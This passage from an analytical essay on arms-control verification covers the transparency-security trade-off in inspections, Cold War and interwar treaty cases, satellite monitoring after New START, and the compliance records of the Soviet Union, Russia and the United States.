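- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning the total value available to both states minus what they would get between them if the deal collapsed.

The right-hand side is the builder's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most it can lose by cheating, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that the monitor finds out. The monitor will see weapons that work, and it may find traces of an investment that has not yet succeeded.

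Let δ be 0.9, λ be 0.1, S be 2, k be 0.1 and W − V be 5. The temptation is then 0.35, and the condition becomes 0.18 + 1.62τ ≥ 0.35, so the detection rate τ must be at least about 0.105. If the deal saves the two states only half as much, so that S is 1, the required rate triples to about 0.32. If S stays at 2 but the new weapons matter less, so that W − V is 3, the deal holds without monitoring. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than a ban on all of them.

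If the monitor's own intelligence falls short of this *transparency requirement*, the builder can raise τ by letting inspectors in. An *open deal* of this kind has to meet the same condition, with the higher detection rate and with payoffs that allow for what the monitor may have learned. It also has to meet a *security requirement*. Let M be the payoff the monitor could get by attacking or arming while the builder is open to inspection. Where M is more than the monitor would get from going back to life without a deal, the requirement is

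1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total benefit to be divided, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. The left-hand side is 1 for the current period, which the two states have already divided, plus what each could secure by openly breaking the deal. The monitor could exploit what its inspectors have seen, and the builder could throw them out and start arming. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

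To continue the example, let V be 0.6 and W be 5.6. The monitor would then get 7.4 if the deal collapsed and it had learned nothing from inspections. The inequality holds as long as M is no more than about 9. Inspections can thus improve the monitor's military prospects somewhat, but beyond that limit they ruin the deal. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between the two requirements the *transparency–security trade-off*. When it is severe, any inspection good enough to reassure the monitor is too dangerous for the builder.

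In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. This seems to contradict the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which no inspection system could deter a state with enough to gain from cheating. Much of the difference comes from timing. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a cheater that is certain to get caught enjoys a full period's advantage before its rival responds. Coe and Vaynman assume short periods, so a state that starts building weapons achieves little before the state monitoring it can react. Their result is therefore most convincing for weapons that take years to build.

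### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example of a state that refused full inspection with little to hide. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to want access to that office, which was also responsible for concealing weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so his refusal was also reasonable. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

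Coe and Vaynman argue that, without the trade-off, inspections could have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. As evidence, they cite American investigators who established the truth at modest cost after the invasion. But those investigators worked in a country under military occupation, so their success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved with Saddam in power. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that no inspection could prove that Iraq had stopped. After the war, the Arms Control Association warned against both expecting too much of on-site inspections and drawing false confidence from them.

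The great powers between the world wars are a closer match for today's. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and neither provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and could hardly pass for a merchant ship, so spies and newspapers were enough to detect one. In 1921 a British official wrote that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" of a new battleship or submarine. Nobody could detect a small excess in tonnage this way, but the Admiralty thought a large one would soon be discovered.

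Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscription could turn civilians into soldiers and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors had already worked in Germany, where the victors of the First World War imposed them, but Britain did not want them at home. It had promised to help protect France against Germany, and its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspectors might have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The Americans worried that the Japanese would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

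The naval limits held down battleship building for over a decade, then collapsed for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Germany and Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Inspectors could not have prevented this open withdrawal, because verification can show that a rival is still complying but cannot make it want to continue.

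Coe and Vaynman compare two pairs of Cold War negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. SALT I succeeded in 1972, by which time both sides could count launchers from space. This fits the theory, but the balance of forces had changed too. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would have locked in the American lead in numbers, which gave Moscow another good reason to refuse.

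The second pair is the two rounds of talks on the INF Treaty. In the first, the Reagan administration proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials later called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast-cereal factory. As a deal came closer, the administration realised it did not want Soviet inspectors moving freely through American defence plants, and moved to the narrower system of scanning at the factory gate.

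In Moscow, the change was more political. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that they would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The civilians had concluded that the military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment, and they overruled him. The trade-off therefore became milder partly because different people were judging it. That makes the theory harder to test, since a government that wants a deal may convince itself that inspections are safe, and one that does not can always call them spying.

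According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very important rivalries, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been safe.

### Doubt as an opening

If governments' views of a rival affect whether they accept inspections, a change in those views can make a deal possible. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that political volatility, such as a new leader or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because other states become less sure of what they thought they knew about the rival. The rival does not have to become a friend, as long as it no longer seems certain to cheat.

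Suppose that a deal is worth 2 to a state if its rival complies and −5 if the rival cheats undetected. Close monitoring costs 0.5 and catches nine cheats in ten before they do any harm. If the state thinks its rival has only a 10 per cent chance of complying, the deal is worth −0.75 even with monitoring. At 50 per cent, the deal is worth 0.25 with monitoring and −1.5 without, so it is worth making only if the state can monitor its rival.

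Vaynman calls this path *risking*. In the opposite case, *hedging*, states that got along well enough without a written agreement become less sure of each other and sign one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. The INF talks are an example of risking. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Gorbachev's aides had been trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections would affect American policy.

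Vaynman supports the argument with statistical analysis of arms-control agreements and with case studies. But volatility cannot be enough by itself, because governments change often and arms-control agreements are rare. Political change can also destroy an agreement, as it did with the naval treaties. Still, the argument shows that beliefs about a rival matter even when monitoring is good. When monitoring is neither perfect nor free, a state needs at least some hope that its rival will comply before inspections are worth having.

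### Which weapons can states monitor?

The naval treaties suggest that how well verification can work depends largely on the weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this idea for technologies with both military and civilian uses, which nearly all technologies have. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A weapon that looks like a civilian product needs closer inspection. If the technology is widely used, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

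Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into four groups. Some changed over time and appear more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Few obstacles (2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections risky, but often unnecessary (16 cases, including warships) |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Close inspection necessary, but the risk is bearable (6 cases, including nuclear material) | "Dead zone": inspections both necessary and dangerous (5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons) |

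Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Moscow wanted the American space shuttle on the list. Washington said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find an acceptable way to prove it. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

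The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement in the dead zone, and it has serious verification problems. States can evidently sign a treaty they cannot verify, so the theory is better at explaining which agreements states can check than which ones they sign. The classifications also come from the same study as the theory, and the most favourable group contains only two cases, so its good record does not prove much.

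Vaynman and Volpe also offer another explanation for why SALT I succeeded where the 1964 freeze had failed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and military missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. A few years later the military missiles were in hardened silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. On this view, verification became easier because the missiles were easier to identify, as well as because satellites had improved. The two explanations are compatible, and one failure followed by one success is not enough evidence to show which change mattered more.

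Long-range nuclear missiles thus remain among the easier weapons to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, and suggest that for such technologies states might do better to restrict actions that others can observe than to restrict what they own.

### Can satellites replace inspectors?

For now, the nuclear powers have little choice but to try to make verification take the place of trust. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and its data exchanges stopped in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed the treaty's February 2026 expiry in *The Aftermath* and judged it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors would visit one another's territory any time soon.

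American intelligence has managed fairly well without inspections. In January 2025, almost five years after the last one, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits, though it judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring can detect significant violations. This is encouraging, but if Russia did not attempt a large build-up, it is still unknown whether satellites would have detected one in time. American analysts could also draw on knowledge from nine years of inspections, which is becoming outdated.

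Morić and Korda propose to fill the gap with *cooperative technical means*, under which each state helps the other monitor its weapons by satellite. A state would open a silo or submarine hatch when the other side asked, within an agreed time, and would paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers. It could remove a missile's nose cone so that the other side could use satellite images to count the objects underneath. The states would also resume exchanging data.

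Much of this looks feasible. Government satellites can make out details of 10 centimetres or less, which makes their images about three times as sharp as most high-resolution commercial ones. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and needs heavy vehicles, so frequent satellite passes should catch it. A government can also publish commercial images as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do.

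Still, a satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so it can establish only the largest number of warheads that a missile might be carrying. It cannot see into a warhead depot, and a cheating state could put an inflatable dummy in a silo. Morić and Korda write at one point that their scheme could match the transparency of New START, but their concession elsewhere that it would at first be less likely to detect violations is more plausible.

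The scheme also reduces, but does not remove, the trade-off between transparency and security. Satellites reveal less about a base than inspectors on the ground would. But Russia and China put missiles on mobile launchers partly so that an enemy cannot find them, and they may not want to display those launchers on request. Morić and Korda would let them remove or hide the markings when launchers go on patrol, which helps keep the launchers hidden but makes the count less certain. A state could also stop cooperating at any time, as Russia did with New START. Its rival would at least notice at once, and would learn something from a refusal to open a silo.

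The most serious weakness is that satellites are worst at detecting the fastest form of breakout. Both sides can expand their deployed arsenals without new silos by loading warheads from storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. A state might pass off some of this work as maintenance. Analysts would probably notice an unusual amount of it, but they could not be sure how many warheads had been loaded.

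A treaty could avoid this problem by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, as START I did, instead of counting the warheads actually loaded. If that number is the most the missile can carry, the two sides only have to count missiles by satellite, and uploading no longer breaks the limit. But American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can carry eight. Counting them at eight would add 800 to 900 warheads to the official American total, even if no more were loaded. The two sides would then have to raise the cap or give up missiles they now have.

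## How well have the Soviet Union and Russia kept their agreements?

Moscow has mostly kept to the numerical limits it accepted on long-range nuclear forces, which American satellites and inspectors could check. Its worst violation was of a ban that outsiders could hardly check. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, Moscow's rival as well as its treaty partner, so the best-established violations are the two that Moscow later admitted.

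### The secret biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and set up verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to slides on the Soviet programme from CISSM (2013), a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

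The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since the late 1920s and went on to expand it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971, around the time President Richard Nixon closed the American programme. Leading Soviet biologists had argued that genetic engineering could produce more effective weapons. They also wanted military funding for a field in which Soviet science had fallen behind.

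A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the weapons work. Its scientists bred anthrax and plague bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, and its plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, had a 20,000-litre fermenter. Most employees heard a cover story about civilian research or defence against germ attacks. At one virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive.

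Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Until 1971 American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. But according to the CISSM slides, none of the available Politburo papers mention those reports, so there is no evidence that they influenced the decision.

The West got its first strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had gathered much more intelligence, but they took no concerted action. According to David Kelly's chapter in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (2002), their leaders took notice only after a defection. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain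 in October 1989. Even then, London and Washington confronted Moscow privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Detection deters cheating only if other states respond to it, and for most of the programme's life Britain and the United States did not.

In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes. Long negotiations over the visits had given the institutes time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials falsely claimed a quarantine to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

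President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. CISSM (2019) calls this the only time a superpower has admitted to totally violating an arms-control treaty made since the Second World War. In September 1992 the U.S., U.K. and Russian governments announced that Russia had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and would take further steps to show that it was complying. British and American teams returned to Obolensk and, in 1993 and 1994, visited three new non-military sites, where they found evidence of biological activity since 1975, including space for weapons-filling lines. Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the process had collapsed by 1996.

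Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin fully controlled the people running the biological weapons programme. In 1986 the Politburo began setting deadlines for destroying the stockpiles, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, and advanced research continued. Yeltsin later complained that officials were stonewalling his own deputies. Russia's admission that the programme had existed did not lead to verified compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Russia has since returned to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

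### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inland could also help guide interceptors and so prepare the way for the nationwide missile defence that the treaty banned. In 1983 the United States accused Moscow of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border.

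The radar was 30 storeys high, so Soviet officials could not deny that it existed. They said it was for tracking spacecraft. In an internal note, Katayev (1986), a party official who worked on the defence industry, conceded that its position and orientation contradicted the treaty.

The motive seems to have been to save money. Drawing on a history by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a legal site, such as Norilsk in the Arctic, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for such a project. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site and relied on the cover story.

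Moscow responded with its own accusations, including one about a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. In August 1988 Washington declared that new strategic arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev, who wanted such an agreement, first offered to put the station under international staff, then agreed in September 1989 to take it down without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar "an open violation" of the treaty. Demolition began in May 1990, and the two sides signed START I the following year.

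Pressure worked here because Moscow could not hide the violation and wanted something the United States was withholding. Neither was true of the biological programme for most of its history.

### What Moscow destroyed

The Soviet Union also carried out large cuts. Of the 2,692 missiles the two sides destroyed under the INF Treaty, 1,846 were Soviet, more than twice the American number. Moscow finished by the treaty's deadline of June 1991, with American inspectors watching.

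START I limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, as counted by the treaty's rules, from December 2001. The Soviet Union had more than 10,000 in 1990, and Russia had about 5,500 when the limit took effect. Some of the reduction happened because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and American money helped pay for the dismantling. Both made compliance easier, but the missiles and silos were still eliminated.

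*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia also met all the New START limits by the February 2018 deadline. Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads, against a cap of 1,550. New START was a less demanding test than START I, because Russia was already under two of its three limits when it took effect in 2011.

Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, agrees in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) that Russia consistently complied with START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START. His paper is mostly a list of Russian violations, so he had no obvious reason to invent a record of compliance.

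### The 9M729 missile

According to Ford, Russia was openly seeking to end or change the INF Treaty by 2004. Around the same time, it secretly began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, and it started flight tests in 2008. The United States raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014. Russia later deployed several battalions of the missile.

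The treaty's ban began at a range of 500 kilometres, but a state could test a sea- or air-launched missile beyond that range from a fixed launcher on land. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had exploited this exception by first firing the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then firing the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

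Russia said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed journalists and foreign officers what it said was the missile's canister. The display could not prove the missile's range. The American case was also hard to check, because the United States kept most of its evidence secret.

Russia also made three main charges against the United States:

| Russian charge | American reply |
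|---|---|
| The missile-defence base in Romania used a type of launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships | The land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them |
| Target missiles for missile-defence tests had banned ranges | The treaty allowed such boosters for research and testing |
| Armed drones met the definition of a ground-launched cruise missile | A drone returns to base, while a missile flies one way |

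The charge about the launcher was the most serious. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the same family of launcher as the one at the Romanian base. The test made Russia's worry easier to understand, though it did not prove that the base could have fired such a missile. Inspections might have settled the question, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

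Ford says the United States left the treaty in August 2019 because Russia had refused for years to comply. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* accepts that Russia was probably cheating but calls the withdrawal a mistake, arguing that it freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles and made the two sides look equally guilty.

The US withdrawal ended a situation in which only the United States was keeping to the ban. But it was unlikely to work as a punishment, because the threat to end a treaty deters a state only if that state wants the treaty to continue, and Russia had wanted to end this one for about 15 years. Krepon speculates that the Russian General Staff had never accepted Gorbachev's concessions and wanted the missiles back.

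After the treaty ended, President Putin said that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States did. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed that Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry dropped this moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. Two months later Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but if the figure is right, the Russian claim about the missile's range was false.

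### Suspending CFE and New START

Russia openly stopped carrying out two other treaties. One, the CFE Treaty, limited heavy weapons in Europe and required data exchanges and inspections. Russia suspended its duties under the treaty in December 2007, complaining that NATO countries had not ratified a 1999 revision that Russia had ratified. The NATO countries were holding back because Russia had not kept parallel promises, including one to remove its troops from Moldova. Both complaints had a factual basis, but the treaty allowed only withdrawal, not suspension, so Washington counted Russia as violating it from then on.

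After New START inspections were paused for the pandemic, Russia refused in 2022 to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Putin said that Russia would return only if the United States ended that support and France and Britain joined arms-control talks. In giving these reasons, Russia did not accuse the United States of exceeding the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March and its notifications starting in June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures.

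Russia promised to stay within New START's numerical limits. The U.S. government's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* expresses "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above those limits in 2024. American officials judged that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Because Russia was refusing verification, the United States could not determine that Russia had complied with the warhead limit throughout the year, and called this a serious concern.

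This finding casts doubt on Russia's compliance with the warhead limit but does not prove a violation. The findings on inspections, data, notifications and meetings are much firmer because Russia openly refused all four. The U.S. government did not conclude that any of this non-compliance threatened American national security.

Russia could easily have gone slightly over the cap. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The total changes whenever a submarine enters or leaves long maintenance, so returning one to service too early could have pushed Russia over. When the United States raised its concern, Russia repeated its promise but would not discuss the details. It later offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired.

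### Nerve agents and tear gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare and destroy their chemical weapons and never to use any. Russia declared almost 40,000 tonnes, the largest stockpile in the world. It missed its early deadlines and had destroyed nothing by April 2001, but it finished in September 2017. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction.

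Those inspectors could confirm only that Russia had destroyed what it declared. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after contact with the poison. In August 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW confirmed the chemical findings in both cases but did not say who was responsible. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, and Russia denied involvement in either poisoning. If Russia was responsible, it had kept or made nerve agents outside its declared stockpile. Poisoning one person takes so little agent that no inspection of declared sites could rule out a hidden supply.

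The evidence from the war in Ukraine varies in quality. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as "a method of warfare". OPCW (2025) linked CS, a common tear gas, to three alleged attacks near the front in October 2024. This was one of several such confirmations. The OPCW's laboratories identified the chemical from samples, but that does not by itself show who used it. Other evidence points to Russia. A Russian battalion commander said in May 2023 that his men had dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*.

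Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Dutch and German intelligence agencies have called Russia's use of banned chemicals "standardized and routine", according to an Associated Press report cited in T4P's *How Russia Uses Chemical Agents Against Ukrainian Military Personnel*. Ukraine (2026) counts more than 12,500 incidents, but no independent party has checked that total, and the OPCW's reports confirm only the use of CS, a tear gas. Russia denies the charges. The evidence that it has repeatedly used tear gas in battle is strong, but the chloropicrin charge relies more heavily on governments that support Ukraine.

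### How reliable is the accuser?

The US government has published reports on other countries' compliance since 1984, and the early ones covered only the Soviet Union. All of these reports are one party's findings, and American officials have often had reasons to stress Soviet or Russian cheating. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2020 report appeared while the Trump administration was leaving several agreements. It also noted that the report offered little public evidence for some charges and found the United States fully compliant.

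One of the early charges was wrong. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said that Moscow had probably exceeded this. The evidence was seismic. Analysts estimate the size Y of an explosion, in kilotons, from the magnitude m of its shock waves:

m = a + b log₁₀Y

The values of a and b depend on the rock. The Americans had worked them out largely from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is colder and carries the waves better, so the same explosion registers as larger.

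If b is 0.8 and the Soviet rock adds 0.35 to the magnitude, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons without a correction. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 from the magnitude would still get about 230 kilotons. American analysts did make a correction, and much of the dispute was over whether it was large enough. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. Ford concedes that this joint work showed that the Soviets "had not been cheating".

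The Reagan administration's charge that Moscow supplied fungal poisons for use in war, the so-called yellow rain, has also held up badly. The CISSM slides conclude that the Soviet programme never produced such poisons. Since 2019 Washington has accused Russia of carrying out very small nuclear explosions despite its testing moratorium, a charge that remains unresolved. Washington has kept the evidence secret, and it said in its 2020 report that it did not know how many, "if any", had taken place in 2019. Russia, which has since revoked its ratification of the test ban, denies the charge.

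But the same series of reports was right about the biological weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar when Moscow was denying both. The most reliable American findings are those that Moscow later admitted, those that independent evidence supports, and those that favour Russia. A secret assessment of a technical question deserves more caution, especially if Washington already wants to leave the agreement.

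### What separates the kept agreements from the broken ones?

| Obligation | Could outsiders check it? | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy INF missiles, 1988–91 | Yes, inspectors watched | Completed |
| START I and New START limits, to 2022 | Yes, by satellite, data and inspection | Kept |
| Destroy declared chemical weapons | Yes, inspectors watched | Completed late |
| ABM Treaty rule on radar sites | Yes, by satellite | Broke, then corrected |
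| CFE limits and inspections | Yes, by data and inspection | Openly stopped in 2007 |
| INF ban after 2001 | Partly, without inspections | Broke in secret, by US findings |
| Ban on undeclared chemical weapons | Hardly | Probably broke |
| Biological weapons ban | Hardly | Broke in secret for about 20 years |

The table fits the idea that Moscow keeps limits that others can verify and breaks bans that they can't verify. The difference may be even larger than the table shows, because violations of a ban that no one can verify are the most likely to remain unknown. The radar is an exception, because Moscow built it even though American satellites could see it, but that visibility did help to reverse the violation.

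Ford argues instead that Moscow cheats when relations with Washington are hostile and complies when they improve, but the dates do not fit well. The Soviet Union expanded its biological programme during the détente of the early 1970s and continued it through the friendliest years of the Gorbachev era. Russia kept the New START limits after it seized Crimea in 2014, when relations were very bad.

Moscow's compliance may depend as much on what it gained from an agreement as on whether others could check it. The strategic treaties also limited American missiles, so breaking them risked an American build-up. The biological weapons ban gave Moscow no such reason to comply, because the United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. The INF Treaty had lost much of its value to Russia by the 2000s, since it did not restrict China or Russia's other neighbours. Perkovich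 argues in *No Losers* that a party becomes more interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance shifts against it. He adds that cheating may be less risky for a state without a free press or rival parties.

These two explanations are hard to separate, because the treaties that restrained American missiles also had the best verification. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992, which had no verification, offer a partial test. In these political commitments, Washington and Moscow each promised to withdraw or destroy many short-range nuclear weapons. The United States says that Russia has kept some warheads for its ground forces that it had pledged to eliminate, but the Federation of American Scientists judges that Russia fulfilled most of its promises. Russia could hardly afford to maintain all those weapons in the 1990s, so it may have kept these promises largely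 because they suited it.

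## How well has the United States kept its agreements?

American officials often say that Washington leaves treaties openly, while Moscow stays in them and cheats. The contrast is largely fair. Nobody has found an American counterpart to the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the United States gave the required notice before it left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. But it destroyed the last of its chemical weapons 11 years after its final deadline, and in the 1980s it tried to reinterpret the ABM treaty when the limits became inconvenient. Its rivals also cannot be sure how long it will stay in any agreement, even if it complies until it leaves.

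### Leaving the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. Bush wanted a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned, to guard against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. He had campaigned on missile defence in 2000 and spent months trying to persuade Putin to abandon the treaty jointly.

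Critics, including leading Senate Democrats, replied that the treaty still allowed years of testing. They also warned that Russia and China would build more missiles to overwhelm American missile defenses.

Putin called the decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. Despite the decision to withdraw, Bush and Putin had signed a new agreement, the Moscow Treaty, three weeks earlier.

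The long-term effect of the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is harder to judge. In March 2018 Putin presented several new strategic weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and called them a response to the withdrawal, though Russia may have wanted them anyway. By then the United States had deployed only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. The treaty had allowed 100 at a single site, but had banned using them to defend the whole country. The Trump administration's planned Golden Dome, a layered shield partly based in space, gives Russia more reason to worry. The Federation of American Scientists argues that such a shield is incompatible with each side accepting that it is vulnerable to the other's missiles.

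### Leaving Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, and they shared the photographs. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the United States left the treaty that November. The administration complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, kept aircraft away from part of its border with Georgia, and refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. It also said that Russia was using its own flights to identify targets in the United States.

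Critics of the withdrawal mostly agreed that Russia had broken the rules. But they thought the restrictions the United States had already imposed in retaliation, including on flights over Hawaii, were a better remedy than leaving. American satellites could replace most of the lost photographs, but many European allies had no such satellites and wanted the treaty to continue.

Russia stayed in the Open Skies Treaty for another year after the United States withdrew. It asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs of Russia to Washington, and began to leave when they did not give the assurances it wanted. It completed its withdrawal in December 2021, after the Biden administration declined to rejoin. Because of the American withdrawal, the allies also lost their flights over Russia.

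The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty was lawful under the treaty but disputed at home. A 2019 law required the administration to inform Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration did not do so, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional.

### Changing what a treaty means

In October 1985 the Reagan administration tried to loosen the ABM Treaty's limits by reinterpreting them, without withdrawing from the treaty. The treaty forbade both sides to develop, test or deploy missile defences in space, where Reagan hoped to use lasers and other new weapons under his Strategic Defense Initiative. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban covered only the technologies of 1972, when the treaty was signed, such as interceptor missiles and radars. An agreed statement attached to the treaty provided that the two sides would discuss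 limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if they appeared. Under this *broad interpretation*, the United States could develop and test lasers in space, and would have to consult Moscow only before deploying them.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new, broad reading. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and concluded in 1987 that officials had told the Senate in 1972 that the treaty banned such tests. Congress then refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional, narrow reading. The administration still insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would follow the narrow one. President Clinton dropped the broad reading in 1993.

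The United States never carried out the disputed tests, so it did not violate the treaty. But the administration had hoped to loosen its own limits while keeping Moscow's, rather than openly leave a treaty that no longer suited it. Congress stopped the administration, whereas no Soviet institution could have stopped the planners of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

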